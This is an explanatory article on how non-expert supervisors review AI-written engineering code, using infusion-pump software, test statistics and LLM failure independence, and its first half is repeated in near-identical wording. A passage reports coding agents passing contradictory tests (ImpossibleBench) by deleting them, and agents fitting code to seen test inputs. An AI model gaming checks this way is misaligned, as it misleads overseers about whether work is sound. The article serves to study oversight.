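# Human oversight of AI-generated engineering work: when non-expert supervisors can and cannot catch rare failures

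## What a reviewer of AI-made engineering work has to do

Human oversight of AI-generated engineering work means having a person decide whether code, a calculation or a design from an AI system is good enough to use. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from large collections of text and produce text or code on request, or "agents" built on them, which carry out chains of steps such as writing a program, running it and repairing it. The reviewer is sometimes an engineer who could have done the job by hand, but is often a non-expert supervisor, someone responsible for accepting work without the knowledge to produce it or judge it unaided.

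AI tools spread first in software. Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) reported in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* that most software developers were already using them. By June 2026, the software engineer Addy Osmani had written in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that the hard part of engineering had moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it. This was a practitioner's judgement, based on daily work with coding agents. AI use is further behind in the design of machines and devices. Göpfert and colleagues found that yearly publications combining AI and engineering design rose sevenfold between about 2017 and 2024, though this counts papers rather than products.

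Suppose, for example, that a manufacturer has had an AI agent write a new version of the control software for an infusion pump, a device that delivers fluids such as nutrients and drugs into a patient's body in controlled amounts. A project manager who does not program must accept the software or send it back. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the pumps, such software governs much of the user interface, keeps the pumping mechanism at the prescribed rate and performs key safety functions, and it can run to more than 100,000 lines of code.

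An AI system wrote the code for the pump in this example, but the pump itself contains no AI. It runs an ordinary program that an engineer can read and test. A pump that used a trained model to adjust doses as it ran would be a different case, with different evidence.

The manager has reason to be careful. The FDA's *Infusion Pumps* counts about 56,000 adverse event reports and 87 recalls from 2005 through 2009, with 14 of the recalls in the most serious class. User error explains some of the events, but the agency traces many to design and engineering flaws.

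### The basic terms

The manager starts from a specification, the written statement of what the design must and must never do. For the pump, it might require delivery at the programmed rate, an alarm when the tubing is blocked, and no infusion without confirmation from the user. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) states that a specification usually gives the means and criteria for checking whether the product conforms to it.

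Verification checks that the work meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification describes what users and the world need. For validation, the FDA, as quoted by Medical Device Network, refers to specifications that "conform to user needs and intended uses". The FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* includes a screen that doesn't make clear whether to enter the patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. Suppose the specification requires only that the pump accept a weight and compute the dose from it. Code that does this passes verification, but if a nurse enters 154 for a patient who weighs 154 pounds and the pump treats the number as kilograms, the patient gets 2.2 times the intended dose. Checking the code against the specification would not catch this, because the mistake is in the specification.

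A fault is a defect in the design, whether or not it has caused harm yet. A failure is the event in which the product does the wrong thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines an error as the step between them, a wrong internal state that a fault produces and that may go on to affect what the product does. A fault is called dormant until it produces an error.

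A recent recall shows the whole chain. In February 2026 the FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* described a defect in the Ivenix large volume pump. If a user entered a rate with two leading zeros, such as 0010, and that rate exceeded the limits in the pump's drug library, then pressing "Back" or "OK" froze the interface and put the pump into a fail-stop alarm. The fault sat in every pump with the affected software. The failure needed all three conditions at once. (The FDA does not attribute this code to an AI system, and human programmers have always produced faults of this kind.)

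A software fix can introduce a new fault. Fresenius Kabi, the pump's maker, released version 5.10.2 to fix the freeze and a separate fault in which the pump miscalculated its remaining battery capacity. The FDA's later *Infusion Pump Correction* reports that the new version could make the pump register a false battery-health value, typically 69%, and then shut down unless someone connected it to mains power. When the FDA analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998, it attributed 242 to software, and 192 of those to defects introduced by changes made after the product first went on the market. So a small revision to a working pump's software deserves about as much suspicion as a new program. This is a problem for reviewers because a coding agent can produce many small revisions.

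*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides a software test into four parts: an input, the program, its output, and the test oracle, which is whatever decides if the output is right. The oracle may be a rule, a reference answer or a person. The review's example is a function that should return true for leap years. Given 1900, it returns false. Checking that output requires a fact from outside the program, that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

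The manager can supply some of the oracles for the pump herself. She can program 10 mL per hour, wait an hour and weigh the fluid. But suppose a tester interrupts a large initial dose, refills the tubing and restarts, and the pump delivers another 3 mL. Whether that is correct depends on whether the interrupted dose should resume, which the manager cannot determine by weighing the fluid. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) starts from the premise that most people who now use AI to generate code cannot reliably verify the result, and it locates the difficulty in knowing the correct answer. An AI system can also supply the oracle, but *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that the AI's judgement can be wrong too.

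In other branches of engineering, there is often no single reference answer. Guo, Li and colleagues, in *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025), built a benchmark of 101 design tasks in nine fields, from control systems to structures, and note that infinitely many controllers could hold a stirred tank at the right temperature. They therefore simulate each design and score its performance against the requirements. Judging a design this way no longer takes expertise, but building the benchmark did. Graduate students and researchers in the relevant disciplines wrote the scoring scripts, and faculty experts reviewed the tasks.

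The miss rate is the share of real faults that a reviewer or a test fails to flag. If the pump code contains 20 faults and review finds 17, the miss rate is 15%. In ordinary work the manager never learns this number, because she sees only the 17 faults that review found. Measuring a miss rate therefore generally means giving reviewers work whose faults somebody already knows.

### Two meanings of "rare failure"

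People who worry about rare failures in AI-made work may have either of two things in mind, and they call for different defences.

One is the rarely triggered fault, a defect that causes failure only under uncommon inputs, timing or conditions. The leading zeros are an example. The FDA's *Smiths Medical Recalls Medfusion 3500 and 4000 Syringe Pumps* describes another, which led to a recall in 2020. Those pumps could deliver too much or too little of a drug, but only if someone interrupted a bolus or loading dose (an amount given quickly at the start or on top of the steady flow), then primed the pump, then restarted the infusion. The recall covered 46,395 devices in the United States and followed four complaints, one involving a serious injury. The fault may have occurred more than four times, since a nurse who sees an odd dose may not suspect the software. A third maker, ICU Medical, had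 to correct its Plum Duo pump in 2025 because two sequences of programming events and alarms could leave the interface unresponsive, according to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* for that device.

Faults like these go unnoticed mainly because they are hard to find by testing. Each step in the Medfusion sequence works when a tester tries it alone, so even a perfectly alert tester will miss the fault unless she thinks to try the whole sequence. If a user can take 20 different actions at the pump, there are 8,000 possible sequences of three actions and 160,000 of four, even without varying the drug, the rate or the battery level. The FDA says that comprehensive system-level testing is beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest systems.

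The other meaning is a rare faulty output, one defective piece of work among many sound ones from the same AI system. For example, the agent might produce 200 changes to the pump code, of which 199 are fine and one disables the alarm for blocked tubing. This defect is easy to trigger, and anyone who clamped the tube and listened for the alarm would find it. But a manager who approves ten changes a week would see a faulty one only about once every 20 weeks, and by then she may have stopped running that test.

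Göpfert and colleagues argue that human oversight will probably decline as AI systems make fewer errors, making each remaining error less likely to be caught. They did not measure this, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would mean that risk falls by less than the error rate does. In the benchmark of Guo and colleagues, the best model of early 2025 passed about 34% of the design tasks. Reviewers have an obvious reason to check work from a system that fails about two-thirds of the time. Staying attentive will be harder with later models, once they are right often enough that checking feels like a waste of time.

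A bad change can be rare and also fail only under rare conditions. The one bad change in 200 may contain a fault that appears only after an interrupted dose, and then neither the tests nor a fresh reviewer will help much alone.

### What the reviewer may know, and not know

"Expert" is too coarse a word for the person reviewing the pump code. She may have or lack each of three kinds of knowledge: of the field, of the craft and of the place of use.

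Domain expertise is knowledge of the field, which for the pump means drugs and infusion therapy. A pharmacist or an anaesthetist knows whether an infusion rate is dangerous for a particular drug. They also know that a brief interruption can harm a patient on a drug with a short half-life, which the body clears quickly, even if another patient would not notice it.

Knowledge of the craft means knowing how such things are built, which involves code in this case and load paths or circuits in others. One problem the FDA lists is "key bounce", in which the pump registers one keystroke as several, so that a user who enters 10 mL per hour gets 100. A programmer who reads the routine for key presses can see that it doesn't filter out repeats. A pharmacist would recognise at once that 100 is the wrong dose but wouldn't know where to look in the code.

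The reviewer also has to consider how the pump will be used on the ward. The FDA describes a patient who returns from a walk and forgets to plug in the pump. The low-battery alarm sounds too quietly for anyone to notice, and the pump shuts off. The FDA also describes false alarms that make users less responsive to all alarms, and long fingernails that wear the print off the keys. A nurse could have predicted most of these problems, but they rarely appear in a specification. Göpfert and colleagues warn that an AI system may overlook requirements that seem obvious to people and are hard to express.

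A reviewer can be strong in one of these and very weak in the others. The senior programmer who finds the key bounce may not recognize that a dose is ten times too high, and for that part of the decision he too is a non-expert supervisor. Skill at getting good code out of an AI agent is no substitute for any of the three.

### How a machine's work differs from a colleague's

Engineers reviewed each other's work long before AI systems produced any. The FDA describes the traditional method for pump software as one team of engineers systematically reading another team's code. Reviewing an AI agent's work may differ from reading a colleague's.

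Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (May 2026), argues that working with AI assistance demands a better understanding of the system than working without it. His main reason is that AI assistance can remove a check on the programmer's understanding. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand must first understand it, or the attempt fails. Spinellis calls this a built-in control gate. The gate is gone when an AI agent writes the change and the change passes the automatic build and tests. Nothing in the process then shows whether the reviewer understands the code or only believes she does.

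People judge their own understanding badly, which makes the missing gate a bigger problem. Spinellis cites the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little competence in a task tend to overrate themselves because judging a performance takes the same skills as producing it. He also cites the illusion of explanatory depth, in which students' explanations of how a sewing machine or a photocopier works showed that they understood it far less well than they thought. He expects the same to hold for algorithms and software architecture, where knowing why something works matters more than knowing facts about it.

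A language model's faulty code also tends to look like correct code, because the model produces likely continuations of text. Human programmers make mistakes through slips, overload, overconfidence or misread specifications, and a reviewer can often catch these by thinking about the problem differently. Reviewers of AI-generated code are further hampered by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, so they are at a disadvantage before they start reading.

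This is an essay, not an experiment. The psychological studies behind it tested students on things like household devices, and how far their results apply to code review is an open question. Reviewers of human work never had to pass the gate either, since only the author did. This could be seen as an objection, but I think it strengthens the case.

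## What a reviewer of AI-made engineering work has to do

Human oversight of AI-generated engineering work means having a person decide whether code, a calculation or a design from an AI system is good enough to use. The systems are mostly large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text or code on request, and "agents" built on those models, which carry out a series of steps such as writing a program, running it and fixing it. Sometimes the person deciding is an engineer who could have done the work by hand. Often it is a non-expert supervisor, who is responsible for accepting the work but lacks the knowledge to produce it or to judge it unaided.

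Engineers adopted AI for software first. Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues reported in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (2025) that most software developers were already using AI tools. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani judged that by June 2026 the hard part of engineering had moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it. AI use is less advanced in the design of machines and devices. Göpfert and colleagues found that yearly publications combining AI and engineering design rose sevenfold between about 2017 and 2024, but publication counts are a poor guide to how many products AI has helped design.

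Suppose a company that makes infusion pumps has had an AI agent write a new version of a pump's control software, and a project manager who does not program must accept it or send it back. An infusion pump delivers fluids such as nutrients and drugs into a patient's body in controlled amounts. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the pumps, software often controls much of the user interface, keeps the pump at the prescribed rate and performs key safety functions, and it can exceed 100,000 lines of code.

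An AI system wrote the code for the pump in this example, but the pump itself contains no AI. It runs an ordinary program that an engineer can read and test. A pump that used a trained model to adjust doses as it ran would need different evidence.

The manager has reason to be careful. The FDA's *Infusion Pumps* counts about 56,000 reports of adverse events from 2005 through 2009 and 87 recalls, 14 of them in the most serious class. User error explains some of the events, but the agency traces many to flaws in design and engineering.

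### The basic terms

The manager starts from a specification, the written statement of what the design must do and must never do. The pump's specification might require delivery at the programmed rate, an alarm when something blocks the tubing, and no infusion without confirmation from the user. According to the FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), a specification usually also gives the means and criteria for checking whether the product conforms to it.

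Verification is checking that the work meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specification describes what users and the world need, or, in the FDA's words as quoted by Medical Device Network, that specifications "conform to user needs and intended uses". The FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* describes a screen that leaves unclear whether the patient's weight should be entered in pounds or kilograms. Suppose the specification requires only that the pump accept a weight and compute the dose from it. Code that does this passes verification. But if a nurse enters 154 for a patient who weighs 154 pounds and the pump treats the number as kilograms, the patient gets 2.2 times the intended dose. Checking the code against the specification would not catch this, because the mistake is in the specification.

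A fault is a defect in the design, whether or not it has caused harm, and a failure is the event in which the product does the wrong thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes both from an error, which is a wrong state of the system. A fault produces an error, which may or may not cause a failure in the system's external behavior. The paper calls a fault dormant until it produces an error.

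A recent recall shows the whole chain. In February 2026 the FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* described a defect in the Ivenix large volume pump. If a user entered a rate with two leading zeros, such as 0010, and that rate exceeded the limits in the pump's drug library, then pressing "Back" or "OK" froze the interface and put the pump into a fail-stop alarm. The fault sat in every pump with the affected software. The failure needed all three conditions at once. (The FDA does not attribute this code to an AI system, and human programmers have always produced faults of this kind.)

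Fresenius Kabi, the pump's maker, released version 5.10.2 to fix the freeze and a separate fault in how the pump reported its remaining battery capacity. The FDA's later *Infusion Pump Correction* reports that this version introduced a new fault, in which the pump could register a false battery-health value, typically 69%, and then shut down unless someone connected it to mains power. Software changes had also led to earlier recalls. The FDA analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software. In 192 of those, the defect was introduced by a change made after the product's initial production and distribution. A small revision of a working pump therefore deserves about as much suspicion as a new program. This makes the reviewer's job harder, because a coding agent can produce many small revisions.

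People run tests to find faults. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program, its output, and the test oracle, which decides whether the output is right. The oracle may be a rule, a reference answer or a person. In the article's running example, a function that should return true for leap years returns false for 1900. Checking that output requires a fact from outside the program, that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

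The manager can supply some of the oracles for the pump herself. For example, she can program 10 mL per hour, wait an hour and weigh the fluid. But suppose a tester interrupts a large initial dose, refills the tubing and restarts, and the pump delivers another 3 mL. Whether that is correct depends on whether the interrupted dose should resume, which she cannot determine by weighing the fluid. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) assumes that most people who now use AI to generate code cannot reliably verify the result, and it locates the difficulty in knowing the correct answer. An AI system can also supply the oracle, but *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that the AI's judgement can be wrong too.

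In other branches of engineering, there is often no single reference answer. Guo, Li and colleagues, in *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025), built a benchmark of 101 design tasks in nine fields, from control systems to structures. They note that infinitely many controllers could hold a stirred tank at the right temperature, so they use scripts, mostly simulations, to score each design's performance against the requirements. Anyone can now run the check, but only because graduate students and researchers in the relevant disciplines wrote the tasks and scripts, and faculty experts reviewed them.

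The miss rate is the share of real faults that a reviewer or a test fails to flag. If the pump code contains 20 faults and review finds 17, the miss rate is 15%. In ordinary work the manager never learns this number, because she sees only the 17 faults that review found. Measuring a miss rate therefore generally means giving reviewers work with known faults.

### Two meanings of "rare failure"

People who worry about rare failures in AI-made work may have either of two things in mind, and the defences differ.

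One is the rarely triggered fault, a defect that causes failure only under uncommon inputs, timing or conditions. The leading zeros are an example. The FDA's *Smiths Medical Recalls Medfusion 3500 and 4000 Syringe Pumps* describes another, which led to a recall in 2020. The pumps could deliver too much or too little of a drug, but only if someone interrupted a bolus or loading dose (an amount given quickly, apart from the steady flow), then primed the pump, then restarted the infusion. The recall covered 46,395 devices in the United States and followed four complaints, one of which involved a serious injury. The true number of occurrences may be higher, since a nurse who sees an odd dose may not suspect the software. ICU Medical had to correct its Plum Duo pump in 2025 because two sequences of programming events and alarms could leave the interface unresponsive, according to the FDA's *Infusion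 Pump Correction* for that device.

Faults like these are mainly a problem for testing. A tester who tries each step of the Medfusion sequence alone finds nothing wrong, and even a perfectly alert tester will miss the fault if she doesn't think to try the whole sequence. If a user can take 20 actions at the pump, there are 8,000 sequences of three actions and 160,000 of four, even without varying the drug, rate or battery level. The FDA describes comprehensive system-level testing as beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest systems.

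The other meaning is a rare faulty output, one defective piece of work among many sound ones from the same AI system. Suppose the agent makes 200 changes to the pump code, and 199 are fine but one disables the alarm for blocked tubing. This defect is easy to trigger, and anyone who clamped the tube and listened would find it. But a manager who approves ten changes a week gets a bad one about once every 20 weeks, and by then she may have stopped doing that test.

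Göpfert and colleagues argue that as AI systems make fewer errors, human oversight will probably decline too, making people less likely to spot any individual error. They offer no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. If it holds, a lower error rate does not reduce risk proportionally. The best of the 2025 models passed about 34% of the time in the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, and reviewers are unlikely to accept work from such a system without checking it. They are more likely to miss errors from later models, once those are right often enough that checking starts to feel like a waste of time.

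A rare faulty output can also contain a rarely triggered fault. If the one bad change in 200 causes harm only after an interrupted dose, neither the tests nor a new reviewer alone will be much help in catching it.

### What the reviewer may know, and not know

"Expert" is too coarse a word for the person reviewing the pump code, because she may have or lack each of three kinds of knowledge, which are knowledge of the field, of the craft and of the place of use.

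Domain expertise is knowledge of the field, which for the pump means drugs and infusion therapy. A pharmacist or an anaesthetist knows whether an infusion rate is dangerous for a particular drug. They also know that a brief interruption, which another patient would not notice, can harm a patient on a drug with a short half-life because the body clears it quickly.

Knowledge of the craft means knowing how engineers build such things, whether they are writing code, as here, or designing structures or circuits. One problem the FDA lists is "key bounce", in which the pump registers one keystroke as several, so that a user who enters 10 mL per hour gets 100. A programmer who reads the routine for key presses can see that it doesn't filter out repeats. A pharmacist might recognise at once that 100 is the wrong rate but not know where to look in the code.

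The reviewer also has to consider how the pump is used on the ward. The FDA describes a patient who comes back from a walk and forgets to plug in the pump. The low-battery alarm sounds, but the speaker volume is too low for anyone to notice, and the pump powers off. The FDA also lists false alarms that dull users to all alarms, and long fingernails that damage the print on the keys. A nurse could have predicted most of these problems, but they are easily left out of a specification. Göpfert and colleagues warn that an AI system may overlook requirements that seem obvious to people and are hard to express.

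A reviewer can be strong in one of these and lack the others. The senior programmer who finds the key bounce may not notice that a dose limit is ten times too high, so for that part of the decision he is a non-expert supervisor too. Being able to get good code out of an AI agent is no substitute for any of the three.

### How a machine's work differs from a colleague's

Engineers reviewed each other's work long before AI systems produced any. The FDA describes the traditional method for pump software as one team of engineers systematically reading another team's code. Reviewers may be tempted to treat an AI agent as another colleague whose work needs reading.

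Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (May 2026) that working with AI assistance demands a better understanding of the system than working without it. His main reason is that AI assistance removes a check on the programmer's understanding. A programmer who wants to alter unfamiliar code by hand must first understand it, or the attempt fails. Spinellis calls this a built-in control gate. When an AI agent writes the change and the change passes the automatic build and tests, that gate no longer applies, and nothing in the process shows whether the reviewer understands the code or only believes that she does.

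People also tend to overestimate their own understanding. Spinellis cites the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little competence in a task tend to overrate themselves because judging a performance takes the same skills as producing it. He also cites the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand mechanisms such as a sewing machine or a photocopier in far more detail than they do, and he expects the same to hold for algorithms and software architecture.

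Faulty code from a language model also tends to look correct, because the model generates probable continuations of text. Human programmers' errors, by contrast, come from slips, overload, overconfidence or ambiguous specifications, and a reviewer can often catch them by thinking about the problem differently. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, makes the model's errors even harder to catch.

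Spinellis is reasoning here from general psychology, and his essay contains no measurements of code reviewers. Reviewers of human work never had to pass the control gate either, but the author did, so at least one person had to understand the problem, and the reviewer could question that person. When an agent does the work, there may be no such person. In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) uses the title phrase for the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands.

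Passing the tests does not close that gap. *Who Verifies the Builder?* describes ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their written specifications, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. Recorded shortcuts include deleting the tests. A manager who sees only that the tests passed cannot tell this from honest work. This is one reason to record which changes came from an AI system. In *Posts in 2026*, Spinellis notes that such a record can direct a reviewer's focus, because humans and AI fail in different ways. In the main essay, he advises reviewers to be even more vigilant. That advice is sound but limited, because a long run of good work makes reviewers less vigilant.

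### The order of acceptance

The manager's decision about the pump code is the last in a series of steps, and its quality depends mostly on the earlier ones.

1. The company sets a tolerable rate for each kind of failure before anyone sees test results, since otherwise the results tend to become the standard.
2. Testers run the code and work out how low a failure rate their tests can actually support.
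3. The company chooses reviewers so that field, craft and place of use each have someone who knows them.
4. Reviewers who cannot read the code get checks that they can carry out, such as weighing the delivered fluid.
5. AI reviewers go over the same work, with some thought for whether they share the first system's blind spots.
6. Someone arranges the workload so that reviewers are still looking when the bad change arrives.
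7. A named person signs for the release and answers for it.

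## Setting a tolerable failure rate and working out what tests can show

Before anyone tests the new pump code, the company has to decide how often the pump may fail, and that limit depends on the harm a failure would cause. If the screen takes a second too long to refresh, one failure a day might be acceptable. A tenfold overdose can kill, so its limit has to be far lower. In civil aviation, an extreme case, engineers work to a limit of about one failure per billion flight hours for anything that could destroy the aircraft.

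The limit also depends on what other safeguards protect the patient if the failure occurs. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when sensor readings call for it. The designers required no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. The limit could be this loose for a reactor because the plant had other defences, including a simple secondary system that used no software.

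Companies that skip this step tend to guess, and a bad guess leads them to put effort into the wrong part of the system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives the example of a system that fails if a software component and its mechanical back-up both fail, or if a third part fails alone. The back-up fails at a rate of 1 in 100 and the third part at 1 in 100,000. Engineers commonly give the software an implausibly low rate, such as 1 in 10<sup>31</sup>, which makes the third part look like the main danger. But if the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the software, the software and its back-up fail together about once in 10,000, ten times as often as the third part.

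### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

A program that fails on some input will normally fail on it every time. Its failures in use are still a matter of chance, because nobody knows which inputs trigger the remaining faults or when a nurse will enter one. The failure rate *p* is the probability that one use goes wrong, if that use is drawn at random from the operational profile (how often each kind of input or condition occurs in real use). Two hospitals with identical pumps can therefore have different failure rates, because their operational profiles can differ.

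One use succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent uses all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the company needs a test so long that software with a failure rate of *p* would survive it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. At 99% confidence, *n* is about 4.6/*p*. For a device that runs continuously, the same formula works with hours in place of uses.

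Suppose a fault in the pump code causes a failure once in 10,000 uses, and the testers run 1,000 tests. The chance that they see a failure at least once is 1 − 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 9.5%. They would need about 30,000 tests to raise that chance to 95%.

Showing with 99% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most one in 1,000 hours takes about 4,600 hours of testing without a failure. That is a little over six months on one test rig, which a company could manage. The equivalent claim for the reactor software required 4,603 failure-free demands. Littlewood and Wright report that the parties settled on 5,000, using a simulator that the utility already owned.

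For one failure in a billion hours, at 95% confidence, the same calculation gives 3 billion hours of testing, or about 342,000 years on one rig. The table shows the steps in between. Its first four rows use limits from IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems. These are the limits for continuously running functions, as set out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

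| Limit on dangerous failures | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time on one rig |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours (IEC 61508 level 1) | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 million hours (level 2) | 3 million | 342 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours (level 3) | 30 million | 3,420 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours (level 4) | 300 million | 34,200 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours (catastrophic aircraft failure) | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

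Littlewood and Wright call it dangerously misleading to treat 99% confidence as near certainty, because the remaining 1% covers every failure rate from 1 in 1,000 up to software that fails every time. The manager would rather know whether the pump will keep working. If she starts from their neutral assumption, that every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing, then software that has handled *n* demands without failing will handle the next *m* without failing with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 4,602 demands without a failure, the chance of another 4,602 without one is almost exactly one half. The starting assumption is pessimistic, since few finished programs fail half the time, but a better answer requires evidence from outside the test.

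### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The 3/*p* rule holds only if the tests match the operational profile, someone recognises every failure, and the failure rate stays the same from one test to the next. All three conditions are hard to guarantee.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in testing and in later use must follow an identical distribution, not just a similar one. Their example is software with a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The operating records a supplier gives a customer will usually leave the mode out, since nobody counts maintenance as operation. If the customer's own application occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, however long its clean record. They also describe assessors who were told that a piece of software did not depend on GPS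 signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

A long run without failures can also mislead when a fault appears only on a certain date or after a certain number of operations. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020. By the 3/*p* rule, that supports a claim of less than one failure in about 11,700 hours, yet the program would fail the next day. Running more copies in parallel would have added many failure-free hours without exposing the fault any sooner. Their other example is a 16-bit counter that works 65,535 times and wraps around to zero on the next increment.

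For a non-expert supervisor, the hardest condition to meet is recognising failures. If testers overlook half of them, the company needs 6/*p* tests without an observed failure instead of 3/*p*. In general, the number of tests needed is 3/*p* divided by one minus the miss rate. This formula assumes that testers miss failures at random. If the manager doesn't know whether an interrupted dose should resume, she will accept the wrong behaviour every time, so every test of it will count as a pass, however many the company runs.

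Not every passed test counts towards *n*, either. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates debug testing, which looks for faults by trying difficult and suspicious cases, from acceptance testing, which samples ordinary use to estimate how often the product will fail. Zhao's subject is AI built into the finished product, but the distinction comes from conventional software. Testers need to do both, but the number of bugs they find and remove is a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

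Daniels and Tudor conclude from examples like theirs that many software reliability models give untrustworthy results. Ladkin and Littlewood defend the method but partly agree, warning that simply putting in the numbers "generally won't work". They reserve it for software that returns to a known state before each demand, as many reactor protection systems do, or that a tester can treat that way. An infusion pump runs for hours and keeps a record of earlier events, and the Medfusion fault depended on that record. A tester could restore the independence assumption by counting a whole infusion, from switching on to switching off, as one test. But each test would then take hours, and the tests would have to include interruptions and restarts as often as they occur on a ward.

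### When an AI tool rewrites the code after testing

Test evidence applies only to the version tested. Daniels and Tudor say that testing must start again after any change to the software, unless someone can justify why the earlier data are still valid.

This rule is harder to meet when a coding agent keeps changing the code. Suppose the agent's ten changes a week go into a new version of the pump code every Monday. One rig can test that version for 168 hours before the next replaces it. Even if nothing fails, the company can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below one in 56 hours. To reach 4,600 hours within the week, it would need 28 rigs running day and night, and the tests would still miss faults that take more than a week to appear.

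The alternative is to justify the claim that a change left the rest of the program alone. A programmer who has changed three lines in the battery display can argue that the dose calculation is untouched, and colleagues can check the argument. If the agent has rewritten whole files to make the same repair, someone has to establish what else changed, and the manager can't do this by reading the code. It is therefore worth telling the agent to keep its changes small, even if it could produce a tidier program by starting over.

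Littlewood and Wright calculated how much more testing the reactor software would need if it failed a test and was repaired. Regulators had considered repeating the original test of 4,602 demands and ignoring everything that happened before the failure. That can be too lenient, because an early failure is a reason to trust the software less, and perhaps also the people who wrote it. They calculate that if the software fails on the first demand, the repaired version must handle 6,634 demands without failure. If it fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must handle 5,635, and if it fails only on the last, 2,033 are enough.

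These figures assume that the repair introduces no new fault, as the two researchers acknowledge. This matters because later changes caused most of the software recalls in the FDA's older data. The more code an agent rewrites to fix a failure, the less the earlier failure-free operation should count as evidence of reliability.

Littlewood and Wright also point out that software that is repeatedly put through the same test will eventually pass, even if nobody fixes it. A program that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of handling 4,603 in a row without failing. Human teams rarely produce enough versions for this to matter, but an agent can produce 100. If all 100 have that failure rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes, and an automatic process that keeps the first version to pass will deliver it as a success. The manager should ask how many versions failed before this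 one. She should also ask for new random inputs after each rewrite, because an agent that has seen the old ones can fit the code to them.

### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could show that software meets the strictest reliability targets. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a test of one copy would run for over 1.1 million years on average before a failure occurred, and a test of 10,000 copies would still run for 114 years. They then examined two ways around this problem.

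One method was the reliability growth model, in which testers fix faults as they find them, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve to predict the rate of the latest version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate had fallen to about 1 in 1,300 inputs after six repairs. On the fitted curve, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But each successive fault causes failures less often, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Both estimates assume that the curve holds that far beyond the data, which nobody could check.

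The other was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let them vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is roughly one system failure in 100 million hours, and testers can measure each version's failure rate in reasonable time. Without independence, the same three versions could fail as often as once in 100 hours. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to measure them directly, which takes as long as the original test. An experiment by Knight and Leveson had already found that 27 versions of one program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

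AI has made this idea easier to try again, since a company can ask several models for the same program. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested it on 224 programming problems with twelve models and five programming languages. Programs from different models failed on the same tests far more often than independent programs would. Majority voting among five versions raised the average share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independence would have brought. When one model wrote all the versions, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected from independence. The problems came from programming contests, with precise specifications and one correct behaviour. Real specifications are vaguer, and voting would probably work less well when models misread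 the same sentence in the same way.

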